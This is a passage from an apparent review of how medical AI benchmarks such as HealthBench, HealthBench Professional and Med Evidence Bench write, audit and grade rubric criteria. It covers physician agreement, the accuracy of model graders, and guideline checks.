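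Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of specific wording more directly in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions, scored both answers in each pair with the same rubric, and measured how often the correct answer scored higher, counting a tie as half. The results varied widely between grading models when one general rubric was used for every question, and less when the rubrics listed the expected facts. On the hardest pairs, the detailed rubrics scored 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the criteria that checked facts lowered the score to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%. These rubrics were written by models and were not HealthBench's own, but the result suggests that HealthBench's specific criteria are useful because they state facts the grader may not know.

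But a specific criterion can check only what its author thought of. In a second experiment, which covered HealthBench and two other benchmarks, Farrow and colleagues inserted one medical error into an otherwise unchanged answer and graded both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. The score often stayed the same. The rubrics were weakest at catching additions that no author could have foreseen, such as an extra, unsupported diagnosis. Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's management.

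The general instruction to avoid factual errors covers unanticipated errors in principle, so the two tiers complement each other, but how well it works depends on what the grader knows. Farrow and colleagues found that checking answers against retrieved medical sources caught some errors that the rubrics had missed, although it also flagged some of the original answers.

### Which criteria physicians checked

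OpenAI has published 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts in which physicians judged whether a response met a criterion. The verdicts, which Borgohain and Mariathas describe in detail, come from 186 of the 262 physicians, usually with two physicians per case. All of them concern the 34 consensus criteria, with an average of about 1,800 verdicts per criterion. Researchers can use the data to measure agreement in grading and to compare physicians directly with a model grader.

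Agnoli and colleagues repeated that comparison on 3,000 cases and found, as OpenAI had, that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another. They then used GPT-4.1 to grade 35,028 specific criteria, for which they had no physicians' verdicts, and their own coders lacked the clinical training to supply them. Other studies that grade with HealthBench's full rubrics rely on the same evidence. The grader may well do better on specific criteria, since "recommends a double dose" is easier to verify than "contains no errors", but the public data are not enough to confirm this.

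Even for the consensus criteria, the physicians' verdicts validate only the particular grader that was compared with them. Inspect Evals reran the consensus subset on 250 conversations with a cheaper grader, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's o1 model had an error rate of 20.1%, compared with 8% in OpenAI's own results, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 21.8%, compared with 12%. Sampling error alone cannot explain gaps that large. A developer who trains on well-checked criteria but uses a different grader would need to check the grading again.

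None of the later papers on HealthBench describes a physician check of the specific criteria on a comparable scale. Yang and colleagues had two experts review 500 links between specific criteria and the general ones distilled from them, and the experts agreed on 95%. But the experts judged only whether the two linked criteria dealt with the same broad concern. An expert could confirm that a dosing criterion belongs under "medication safety" without considering whether the dose is right.

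The closest thing to a check on the original criteria is the Japanese adaptation. For each of the 79 consultations, a language model drafted Japanese versions of the criteria, and one specialist chose between the draft and a plain translation or wrote a new version. Two other physicians then reviewed the result without knowing where each criterion had come from. Both accepted 93.6% of the criteria unchanged, but that figure measures approval of the adapted list, not the originals. The 149 criteria that the specialists had left as plain translations are better evidence about the originals. At least one reviewer objected to 14.1% of these, or about 21 criteria, compared with 5.0% of the adopted drafts. Across the whole list, the reviewers mostly complained about duplicates, requirements that needed splitting, unclear wording, medical accuracy and the points assigned. Only five criteria still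 contained foreign assumptions.

The same two physicians also graded one response to each consultation. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. This is useful evidence of how reliably physicians can grade complete, detailed rubrics. It is not enough to show whether HealthBench's specific criteria are more or less reliable than the general ones, because it covers only about 1,800 verdicts on Japanese text and the lists probably include some consensus criteria.

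Physicians' own scores on HealthBench are weak evidence of whether they agree with its criteria. Inspect Evals lists a score of 0.13 for physicians who answered the conversations without AI help, and 0.31 for those who could use models from September 2024. The low scores may mean that physicians don't broadly agree with the criteria, or only that they wrote less than they would accept as ideal.

A sample would settle much of this. If two physicians each graded one response per criterion on 1,000 randomly chosen specific criteria, at two minutes per verdict, the work would take about 67 physician-hours. It would give a fair estimate of how often physicians agree when they grade by the specific criteria, though it would not show which of the other 47,500 are faulty. Asking the same physicians whether each criterion belongs in the rubric would also give an estimate of how often they agree on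 the criteria themselves.

### Hours and cost

The later literature does not report how many hours HealthBench took or what OpenAI paid. The only measure of effort comes from Yang and colleagues, who report that the 262 physicians contributed over 11 months and contrast this with their own validation work, which took two experts several weeks. Eleven months is longer than either format of the COHESION trial took, but the result was a complete benchmark with thousands of conversations.

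The missing figure could fall anywhere in a wide range. Each minute that physicians spent per specific criterion would add 809 hours to the total. At two minutes each, the criteria would have taken about 1,600 hours, and at ten minutes about 8,100, not counting training, review or discussion. Grading would also have taken substantial time. At one minute per verdict, the 60,896 verdicts on consensus criteria would have taken 1,015 hours, more than an extra minute on every specific criterion. OpenAI needed those verdicts to test its grader, so that time did not go only toward better criteria, but the comparison shows that even 34 criteria can take a lot of physician time.

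### Guidelines in place of opinion

The most basic objection to HealthBench is that its criteria rest on expert opinion. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a weak basis because it can build in regional biases and the habits of individual clinicians. They see the greatest risk in poorer countries, where local guidelines may differ from what the criteria writers assumed, and point out that HealthBench has little on neglected tropical diseases. They propose linking criteria to specific versions of clinical practice guidelines and giving more weight to criteria with stronger evidence, as rated by GRADE, a standard system for judging how certain medical findings are. They would also add rules for exceptions when the context calls for something else.

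*GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark built automatically from guidelines, adds that HealthBench's physicians gave no clear reason for valuing one point over another. Neither criticism includes a measurement of how many HealthBench criteria are wrong. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies the work of Mutisya and colleagues as a proposal and notes that they ran no evaluation.

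The objection is strongest for specific criteria. If a physician writes a criterion with their habitual dose instead of the recommended one, nobody else may notice. A reference to a guideline would let a reviewer check the dose quickly. Such references are feasible, since *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links every criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a dated version of its source. Recording the version matters especially for training sets, because developers can then find and replace the affected criteria when a recommendation changes.

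The Japanese adaptation supports the complaint about regional bias. Hisada and colleagues graded 18 language models with both the plain translation and the adapted version. On criteria whose text had changed, the verdict differed 17.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% when they merely repeated the grading. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.817, where 1 means an identical order, so the translated test could be used with some confidence to choose between models. The differing verdicts are a bigger problem in training, because each verdict affects the reward for a particular answer.

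The adaptation also shows that even a criterion anchored in a guideline can be wrong for a patient in another country, because American and Japanese guidelines define the stages of high blood pressure differently. The criterion has to link to the guideline that applies to the user, but a conversation does not always reveal where the user lives.

Guidelines are less useful for the consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the 74 separate requirements within the 30 wordings, and a majority vote classed 70.3% as normative, meaning they express a judgement about what a response should do. The individual models' shares ranged from 71% to 91%, so the classification is rough, but all three classed most of the requirements as normative. A pneumonia guideline can specify an antibiotic but is unlikely to cover whether a chatbot should ask a follow-up question before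 answering. Agreement among physicians is more useful for such judgements, as it is in a Delphi study, but it does not remove a bias that the whole group shares.

Some consensus criteria have a factual core, and the objection does apply to them. For example, which symptoms require an ambulance is a medical question that emergency guidelines can help answer. The criterion against factual errors needs outside evidence most, because it contains no facts of its own. Giving the grader access to current guidelines would improve grading on this criterion more than rewording it would.

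Weighting points by the strength of the evidence would be riskier. Some of the most important medical advice, such as calling an ambulance for crushing chest pain, has never been tested in a randomised trial, and a rubric that rewarded only well-studied claims could undervalue it. Physicians would still have to set the points according to the harm at stake, and *GAPS* reasonably argues that they should record their reasons.

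Guidelines are themselves products of expert judgement. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object to treating them as ground truth because they are coarse and can hide uncertainty and differences between patients. They would rather train and test medical models on real patients' outcomes after treatment. Such data could eventually correct a guideline, which a criterion derived from that guideline cannot do. But for checking whether a physician remembered a dose correctly, a guideline is available now and takes minutes to consult.

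## How often physicians agree when they grade by consensus criteria

HealthBench's physicians had endorsed the 34 consensus criteria as a group, but they could still apply them differently. To find out how often they did, Borgohain and Mariathas grouped the 60,896 published verdicts into 29,511 cases, each a combination of one conversation, one response and one criterion. Usually two physicians graded each case. In 22.5% of cases the physicians disagreed, with at least one marking the criterion "met" and at least one "not met".

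The physicians agreed on more than three quarters of cases, but they would often have agreed by chance because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people who answered "met" at random that often would agree on about 65% of cases. Correcting for this gives a kappa of only about 0.37. Physicians also disagree on tasks other than grading chatbot answers. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reached 75.3% concordance on breast biopsies, and only 48% on borderline ones.

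### Physician, criterion or case

Variance measures how far a set of numbers spreads around its average. If 1 stands for "met" and 0 for "not met", the verdicts vary because some physicians are more lenient, some criteria are easier to meet and some responses are better. A variance decomposition estimates how much of the total spread comes from each source. Borgohain and Mariathas fitted this model:

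$$y = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + b_{\text{criterion}} + e$$

Here $y$ is a verdict, $\mu$ is the average verdict, $a$ is a physician's leniency, $b$ is how easy a criterion is to meet, and $e$ is everything else. Physicians' leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, the criterion for 15.8%, and the particular case for the remaining 81.8%.

A physician's pass rate typically differed from the average by six or seven percentage points, while a criterion's pass rate differed by about 17. Differences in how strictly physicians grade therefore explain very little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They also found no sign that physicians agreed more when grading within their own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they had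 graded, so they could have missed a real effect.

The remaining 81.8% of the variance includes both disagreement between physicians and differences in quality that both physicians saw, such as one answer telling the user to call an ambulance and another failing to. The model doesn't separate these because it has no term for the response, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. If two physicians differ on 22% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, 0.11, or about three fifths of the total of 0.18. After subtracting the small part due to leniency, a little under 60% of all the variance comes from disagreement about particular cases, and a little under a quarter comes from differences between cases on which the physicians agreed.

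### What better wording could settle

Borgohain and Mariathas then analysed whether the physicians disagreed on a case, rather than which verdict they gave. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the measure and the statistical model.

An invented example shows how a criterion can matter so much for verdicts and so little for disagreement. Two physicians grade 100 responses on an easy criterion. Both pass 74, both fail 4, and they split on 22. On a harder criterion, both pass 49, both fail 29, and they split on 22. Knowing the criterion helps predict the verdict, because the pass rates are 85% and 60%, but it doesn't help predict a split, because the physicians split on 22% of responses in both cases.

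These small percentages suggest that better-agreed wording would not end most disputes, but they understate how much the criteria differ. Whether two people split on a single case is largely unpredictable even when the underlying rate is known, so no explanation can account for much of the variance. The simplest measure's share, 3.9% of the variance, corresponds to a typical difference of about eight percentage points between one criterion's disagreement rate and the average of 23%. When Borgohain and Mariathas grouped the cases by theme, the rates ranged from 19.2% for expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for seeking context. If rewording could lower every criterion's rate by eight points, physicians would still split on about 15% of cases. Even that is optimistic, because some of the difference between criteria comes from their subject rather than their wording.

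Physicians disagreed more often on criteria with a larger share of normative requirements, as opposed to factual or procedural ones. The odds of disagreement rose by about a fifth for each standard deviation increase in that share. The length of the criterion had no clear effect. Normative share, criterion length and response length together explained 1.2% of the variation in disagreement.

Physicians had endorsed all 34 criteria, so the data allow no comparison with criteria that lacked their agreement. A first reviewer who notices a missing condition, as the panellists in the Dutch Delphi study did, could still prevent many disputes. But the results suggest that further rounds of agreement on an already endorsed criterion would not make physicians grade alike.

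### Missing information

Borgohain and Mariathas found one promising way to reduce disagreement. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately tagged the conversation by the kind of uncertainty it contained. Some conversations were missing information or ambiguously phrased, which a follow-up question could resolve. In others, the medical answer itself was uncertain.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
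|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. A second set of tags gave a similar result, with physicians disagreeing on 35.3% of cases where the conversation gave too little context and 25.8% of cases where it gave enough.

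The tags explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Even so, if the conversations with missing information had the same disagreement rate as those with no uncertainty, disagreement in this subset would fall from about 19% of cases to 13%, a reduction of nearly a third. This estimate assumes that the missing information caused the whole difference in rates.

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child but does not mention the child's weight, and the criterion is "gives a safe dose". One physician assumes the child is a toddler and fails the reply, while another assumes a ten-year-old and passes it. Having five more physicians review and endorse the criterion would not tell either grader the weight. Whoever wrote the conversation can add the weight in a minute, and then graders no longer have to guess it, whichever criterion they are applying. The finding therefore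 supports correcting the conversation over adding reviewers of the criterion.

Developers should still leave some conversations incomplete, because real users leave out details and a model needs to learn to ask for them. For these, the author can write a criterion that covers the gap, such as "asks for the child's weight before giving a dose".

The evidence that missing information causes disagreement is incomplete. Conversations that lack information may also be graded on different criteria, and the reported comparison does not adjust for this. This is a concern because disagreement is high on criteria about seeking context. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a safety test for models that advise on cancer treatment, offers some support for the causal claim. Two oncologists disagreed on 16 of 50 cases, seven of them because clinical information was missing.

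Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested the remedy outside medicine in *Contextualized Evaluations*. They asked people and language models to choose the better of two answers to vague questions such as "Is coffee good for you?". Some evaluators also saw follow-up questions with answers, which gave details such as the user's high blood pressure. The added context raised agreement by roughly three to five percentage points among people and three to ten among models. The gain among people was statistically significant in only some comparisons. The evaluators were choosing between answers, not checking criteria, but the result suggests that adding information helps modestly and does not remove most disagreement.

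In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had graders judge whether models' replies dealt appropriately with the gap. Two independent clinicians agreed on 74% of a sample of 50 replies, with a kappa of 0.47, but they graded no replies to complete messages for comparison. Four model graders were unanimous on 88% of replies when important information was missing, but on only 65% when the shortened message was still answerable. The criterion directly concerned the gap, so it may have been easiest to apply when there was one. This fits the suggestion that a criterion should specify how a reply must handle missing information. It is weak evidence about physicians, because the unanimity figures come from models and Afrasyab alone sorted the messages into these two groups.

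### Two graders, one verdict each

In 94.1% of the HealthBench cases only two physicians gave a verdict, so nearly every split is a tie. Two verdicts per case cannot show whether a split reflects a small minority view or an even division among physicians. A disagreement rate of 22% could arise if 87% of all physicians would pass each response and the rest would fail it, in which case a developer could safely follow the majority. It could also arise if physicians were unanimous on 56% of cases and evenly divided on the other 44%, which would have no majority to follow.

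No physician graded the same case twice, so some splits may reflect a physician's mood or attention that day rather than a lasting difference of opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas mention a study in which pathologists who reread borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own first reading only 53% of the time. They suggest that such inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the case-level remainder, but their data cannot confirm it. If they are right, part of the disagreement would remain even with clearer criteria and fuller conversations. Regrading 1,000 cases at one minute each would test this in about 17 physician-hours.

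The dataset contains no single-author criteria, so it cannot show whether physicians grade more consistently by consensus criteria or by single-author ones. This is its most important limit for choosing between the two.

The Japanese adaptation of HealthBench allows a rough comparison of how often physicians agree under the two kinds of criteria. It uses macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a grader identifies "met" and "not met". A grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of the HealthBench verdicts but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. Hisada and colleagues found a macro-F1 of 0.756 between pairs of physicians grading by detailed criteria that one specialist had settled. For the 52 of these consultations that also have physicians' verdicts on the consensus criteria in OpenAI's data, macro-F1 was 0.728.

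The detailed criteria thus did at least as well, but the difference is small and could have several causes. The Japanese physicians graded different responses in another language, and they reviewed the criteria in the same session, which may have helped them interpret the wording the same way. Physicians using evidence-linked criteria for individual items scored higher still, at 0.904, in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, although that study compared each physician with a reference settled by the others. These results don't suggest that consensus criteria are easier to grade by.

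### The ceiling for automated graders

GPT-4.1, HealthBench's standard grader, has a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. Macro-F1 between physicians ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes. Two physicians who pass 77% of cases and disagree on 22.5% would score about 0.68 overall, slightly below GPT-4.1. This is consistent with what Agnoli and colleagues found.

Disagreement between physicians limits the score a grader can reach, since any verdict on a split case contradicts one of the two physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that this limit explains GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 more than any weakness of the model does. But a grader that was right on every unanimous case would score between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it decided the split ones, so GPT-4.1 must also make mistakes on cases where the physicians agreed.

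*MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compares five model graders with physicians on 6,853 HealthBench cases. The table shows how often each grader matched the physicians when the physicians agreed with one another.

| Grader, strictest first | Physicians said "not met" | Physicians said "met" | Average of the two | All agreed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
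| GPT-5 | 82% | 70% | 76% | 72% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70% | 81% | 75% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68% | 84% | 76% | 82% |
| Nemotron-253B | 55% | 93% | 74% | 87% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 45% | 96% | 70% | 89% |
| Always "met" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 85% |

GPT-5 was the strictest grader and had the lowest overall agreement, so a more capable model does not necessarily grade more like a physician. However, the last column favours lenient graders because most criteria were met. If "met" and "unmet" verdicts count equally, GPT-5 and the smaller gpt-oss-120b tie at 76% and differ mainly in the kinds of mistakes they make.

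Graders can reach higher scores once the physicians' disagreements are resolved. In the Japanese study, physicians and researchers resolved the conflicting verdicts, and the best of nine model graders scored 0.851 against the resolved verdicts. All nine scored above the 0.756 between physicians, but that figure compares physicians with each other, not with the resolved verdicts. Against the resolved verdicts, the first and second physicians on each case scored 0.858 and 0.898. They had an advantage because the resolved verdicts came partly from their own, so the best model may be about as accurate as one physician.

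Graders with similar macro-F1 can give very different scores. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, measured a macro-F1 of 0.693 for the open model Kimi-K2 and 0.670 for the smaller Qwen3-32B, both close to GPT-4.1's. But when all three graded Qwen3-32B's answers on HealthBench-Hard, the score was 14.7 from GPT-4.1, 25.0 from Kimi-K2 and 28.8 from Qwen3-32B itself. A lenient grader does less harm in training than one might expect from these scores, because leniency cancels out when it raises the scores of all answers to a prompt equally.

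Training can also work with a grader weaker than GPT-4.1. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, with the model grading its own answers. Its score on HealthBench-Hard, as graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 14.7 to 50.0. The answers became more complete, but also longer and less clear.

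## Fewer items with more reviewers: HealthBench Professional and Med Evidence Bench

HealthBench's physicians reached consensus on only 34 criteria, and the tens of thousands of case-specific criteria received much less scrutiny. Other projects have had several experts work on every rubric, including its case-specific criteria, and have usually settled for a smaller collection. Their results give some idea of what a second or third expert adds to a criterion one physician could have written alone.

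### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models help clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026), a study that uses it alongside other tests, describes 525 conversations between a clinician and a model, each with its own rubric. The model under test must write the next reply. The tasks cover advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations and the rubrics, which then went through "multi-stage physician adjudication", according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. The statement doesn't include the number of rejected criteria, which would most directly measure what the extra stages achieved.

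The best evidence on the quality of the result comes from outside OpenAI. Kaul and Khurshid counted 1,135 criteria, or about two per conversation, compared with a median of 11 in HealthBench. They used a language model to compare the criteria with clinical guidelines and checked its results by hand. They set aside 150 criteria on matters such as formatting or asking for context, and found a guideline passage that directly supported 881 of the remaining 985 (89%). Of the other 104, 67 were not covered by the relevant guideline, 28 contradicted it, and 9 concerned points on which it reported a lack of evidence or consensus.

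Those 28 contradictions are 2.8% of the clinical criteria. Kaul and Khurshid allow for an error rate of up to 3% in their own classification, so the true figure could be close to zero or about twice as high. A specialist may also have good reason to depart from a guideline for a particular patient, so a contradiction is not always a mistake. Measuring how much the adjudication helped would require the same check on criteria that only one physician had seen. If guidelines support nine in ten clinical criteria, software that searches guidelines could save physicians time by drafting many of them, and physicians could concentrate on choosing which points a reply must contain.

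HealthBench Professional's specific criteria leave models far more room to improve than HealthBench's consensus criteria do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that four successive versions of one of the company's chat models scored between 94.6 and 95.2 out of 100 on the consensus criteria, but between 32.9 and 38.4 on HealthBench Professional. The specific criteria would therefore be more useful for training. However, the test is hard because of how its examples were chosen, not because of adjudication. About a third come from physicians who were deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their natural share, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports.

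OpenAI also measured how much a model gains by writing longer answers. An extra 500 characters raises the score by about 3.0 points on HealthBench, 1.5 on HealthBench Professional and 0.2 on the consensus criteria. The gain may be smaller on HealthBench Professional than on HealthBench because physicians removed some optional details during adjudication, but the professional rubrics are also shorter and their tasks are different.

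Physicians answered the test's questions within their own specialties, with unlimited time and web access. They scored 43.7, slightly below the 48.1 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Several physicians can therefore approve a criterion that a specialist would often not meet unprompted.

HealthBench Professional, with 525 conversations, is smaller than any of the training sets described earlier. OpenAI collects physician feedback in larger volume through a different process. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's network of more than 260 physicians has reviewed over 700,000 model responses, and that researchers turn this feedback into rubrics. At one minute per response, the reviews alone would have taken about 11,700 physician-hours.

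### One criterion's path through an audit

Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language test released in November 2026, shows in more detail how reviewers can check specific criteria. As *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* explains, 14 clinicians from seven hospitals built it. Two advisers set the scope and the writing rules, seven specialists wrote the criteria, three verifiers checked the evidence, and two independent reviewers settled disputes. They produced 1,536 items with 6,411 criteria:

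| Type of item | Items | Criteria | Criteria per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on guidelines | 319 | 319 | 1 |
| Short clinical scenarios | 852 | 3,100 | 3.6 |
| Real laboratory reports | 365 | 2,992 | 8.2 |

This is an average of 916 criteria per writer, about five times HealthBench's average per physician. Probably only a writer and a verifier saw most criteria, because the independent reviewers saw only the disputed ones. The process resembles Surge AI's review process, and its main addition is software that checks each criterion against a library of about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, standards and textbooks.

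One of the benchmark's laboratory cases concerns the risk of liver scarring in a patient with fatty liver disease. An invented criterion for a similar case shows how the audit works. The patient is 70, and the laboratory report contains what is needed to calculate FIB-4, a score that estimates the risk of scarring from age, two liver enzymes and the platelet count:

$$\text{FIB-4} = \frac{\text{age} \times \text{AST}}{\text{platelets} \times \sqrt{\text{ALT}}} = \frac{70 \times 40}{250 \times \sqrt{36}} \approx 1.87$$

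A specialist writes a criterion that the reply should "state that FIB-4 is above 1.3 and recommend further testing for scarring", and submits it with the case and a guideline that gives 1.3 as the cut-off.

The software first recalculates the score and confirms that it is 1.87. It then splits the criterion into separate medical claims, searches the library for passages on each, and compares the conditions in those passages with the patient. These conditions include age, symptoms, other illnesses, medication, units, the laboratory method, and the country and version of the guideline. Here it finds that guidelines commonly use a higher cut-off of 2.0 for people over 65. It returns one of three verdicts on each criterion, "verified", "insufficient evidence" or "applicability mismatch", with reasons and a citation. This criterion gets "applicability mismatch" because the cited rule is real but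 does not fit a 70-year-old.

The software cannot accept or reject anything. Physicians read the finding, change the criterion to require that a reply describe the score as low-risk for the patient's age, and resubmit it. The cycle continues until the numbers, units and thresholds are right and every medical claim has a source passage that applies to the case. If two current guidelines gave different cut-offs for this patient, the independent reviewers would decide between them. A second physician reading the first draft quickly might well have approved it, since 1.3 is a familiar number and the arithmetic is correct.

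The researchers do not report how many criteria the audit changed or removed, or how many hours it took. Each minute a verifier spends per criterion would add about 102 physician-hours across the 6,092 criteria outside the multiple-choice questions, which is feasible for a test of this size. A large training run might need 336,000 criteria, and one minute on each would add 5,600 hours.

### Correct criteria that ask for the wrong thing

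The audit establishes that a criterion is medically correct for its case, but not that a good reply must meet it. For the laboratory reports, 734 of the 2,992 criteria require the reply to state the relevant rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline or consensus statement. Models were prompted only to interpret the case, so a reply could reach the right conclusion and still lose points for not citing a source. Models earned an average of 16.5% of the points on these criteria, compared with 36.6% for applying the rule to the patient.

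The researchers defend the requirement because a named source lets a clinician check the advice. That is reasonable for a tool used by doctors, but a model trained on these criteria would learn to cite Chinese guidelines to everyone. The problem is a general decision about what to reward. Checking a quarter of the criteria one by one would not reveal it, but a short panel discussion of that decision would have covered all 734.

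Another general decision concerns safety. An answer to one of these items earns its share of the available points only if it makes none of the listed dangerous errors:

$$S = \begin{cases} P/D & \text{if no safety error occurs} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $P$ is the points earned and $D$ the points available. In the earlier warfarin example, the answer that told the man to stop his medicine scored 0.1, but under this rule it would score zero however many other criteria it met. The rule stops a model from offsetting a dangerous mistake with easy points, but it also means that one faulty safety criterion can erase the whole score of a good answer. About a quarter of the criteria concern safety, so a developer who could afford only some second readings should start with those.

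Auditing does not remove the reward for length either. When the researchers asked two models for shorter or longer answers, the score rose by about 0.058 on a 0-to-1 scale for each additional 1,000 characters.

### Grading by audited criteria

To test agreement in grading, three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics judged one model's answers to 159 of the laboratory cases. The researchers compared each physician's judgments with a reference built from the other two, and a fourth physician decided whenever those two disagreed. The physicians' mean macro-F1 was 0.904. Agreement between pairs of physicians on HealthBench's consensus criteria was only 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme.

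Part of this gap comes from the method, because HealthBench uses a single physician's verdict as the reference, and such verdicts contain more errors than those settled by two or three people. The physicians in the Japanese study also scored higher against resolved verdicts than against each other.

The published figures allow a fairer comparison of how often two physicians disagreed. On average, a pair disagreed on at most 15.4% of criteria, compared with 22.5% for HealthBench's consensus criteria. This limit follows from the three physicians' error rates. When they split two to one on a criterion, the one in the minority always counts as wrong, because the other two agree. The two in the majority count as wrong only if the fourth physician sides against them. Each split therefore produces at least one error. The error rates were 7.0%, 6.9% and 9.3%, which add up to 23.2%, so the three physicians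 split on at most 23.2% of criteria. Two of the three possible pairs disagree in each split, which gives the 15.4% limit.

A real difference in agreement therefore remains, but the audit may not be the cause. Agreement varied widely within Med Evidence Bench, although every criterion had gone through the same process:

| What the criterion checks | Verdicts | Physicians' mean macro-F1 | Mean kappa |
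|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating a score or index | 120 | 0.962 | 0.92 |
| Avoiding a listed dangerous error | 297 | 0.930 | 0.86 |
| Identifying relevant findings | 174 | 0.873 | 0.75 |
| Naming the right rule and source | 318 | 0.871 | 0.74 |
| Recommending next steps | 234 | 0.809 | 0.62 |
| Applying the rule to the patient | 153 | 0.801 | 0.62 |
| **All criteria** | 1,296 | 0.904 | 0.81 |

Physicians can agree more easily on whether an answer contains the number 1.87 than on whether its advice is good enough, and many of HealthBench's consensus criteria are closer to the second kind of judgment. The laboratory cases also include the patient's complete report, whereas much of the disagreement in HealthBench occurred where information was missing. The graders of the laboratory cases were all senior doctors in one country, and they read answers from only one model. Any of these differences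 could explain the higher agreement.

The project could isolate the effect of the audit by comparing the draft and final versions of each criterion the audit changed, both of which it must already have produced. Three physicians could grade the same answers using the drafts. Lower agreement than with the final versions would show that the revisions had made grading easier. For 1,296 criteria at a minute per verdict, this would take about 65 physician-hours.

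Automated grading worked well with these criteria. A grader based on the open model gpt-oss-120b reached a macro-F1 of 0.930 against the majority vote of the three physicians. The auditing software used the same model, so the criteria may suit this grader better than others.

### Two votes out of three

Voting lets several experts take part at a much larger scale. *MedDialogRubrics* contains more than 60,000 criteria for 5,200 simulated consultations, mostly questions that a competent doctor should ask the patient. One language model drafts the criteria from clinical guidelines, another scores them, and weak drafts go back for revision before any expert sees them. Each remaining criterion then needs votes from two of three experts. Farrow and colleagues note that HealthBench also used a two-thirds threshold, but to decide whether clinicians considered a consensus criterion relevant enough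 to attach to a conversation.

Three votes on each of 60,000 criteria require 180,000 readings, or 3,000 physician-hours at one minute per reading, not counting the criteria that the experts deleted. The project does not report how many criteria the experts deleted or how often they disagreed. These figures would be useful because the votes directly measure agreement on each criterion.

If each of the three experts independently notices a flaw with probability $p$, at least two will notice it, as this rule requires, with probability $p^2(3-2p)$. If a single objection were enough to send a criterion for further discussion, the probability would be $1-(1-p)^3$.

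| Chance that one expert notices the flaw | At least two of three notice it | At least one of three notices it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 70% | 78% | 97% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% |

Voting reliably removes obvious flaws, but it misses flaws that most experts overlook more often than one expert deciding alone would. The wrong FIB-4 cut-off could easily be one of these, and two approving votes would overrule the one physician who spotted it. Voting also prevents one person's taste from removing sound criteria. If each expert wrongly objects to a tenth of the sound criteria, the vote deletes fewer than 3% of them, while the single-objection rule would reopen 27% for discussion.

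*MedDialogRubrics* partly avoids this weakness because the experts also write comments, which the project uses to revise the criteria it keeps. An outvoted physician can still get a cut-off corrected if whoever revises the criteria takes the comment seriously. Any voting scheme should probably handle factual objections this way, since checking a guideline can settle them in minutes, and questions of preference can be left to the vote.

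### What a second author adds

A reviewer who sees a finished list tends to judge what is on it and may not notice what is missing. In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) avoided this by having two oncology fellows, doctors training in cancer care, independently write criteria for each question after seeing the same four model answers. The 282 questions were about pancreatic cancer and came from patients and relatives who had contacted a charity's helpline. A language model merged the duplicate criteria and kept everything that only one fellow had written. A third fellow then chose which criteria to keep and set the final points. This produced 3,130 criteria, about 11 per question.

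The merging step recorded who had written each criterion, so the project could calculate how far the two lists overlapped across the whole set. The paper gives no such figure, but it does show one merged list, for a question about treatment:

| Content of the criterion | First fellow's points | Second fellow's points |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment depends on the stage | 10 | 5 |
| Surgery is preferred when the tumour can be removed | 10 | 3 |
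| Chemotherapy is the backbone of treatment | 10 | 3 |
| Radiation is a possible treatment | 10 | 2 |

Only the first fellow wrote criteria on the concept of a removable tumour and the names of the main chemotherapy regimens, and only the second wrote one on the location of the cancer. The fellows shared the other four of the seven criteria. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate merging, so it is weak evidence of the typical overlap. The fellows had also read the same model answers, which may have made their lists more alike.

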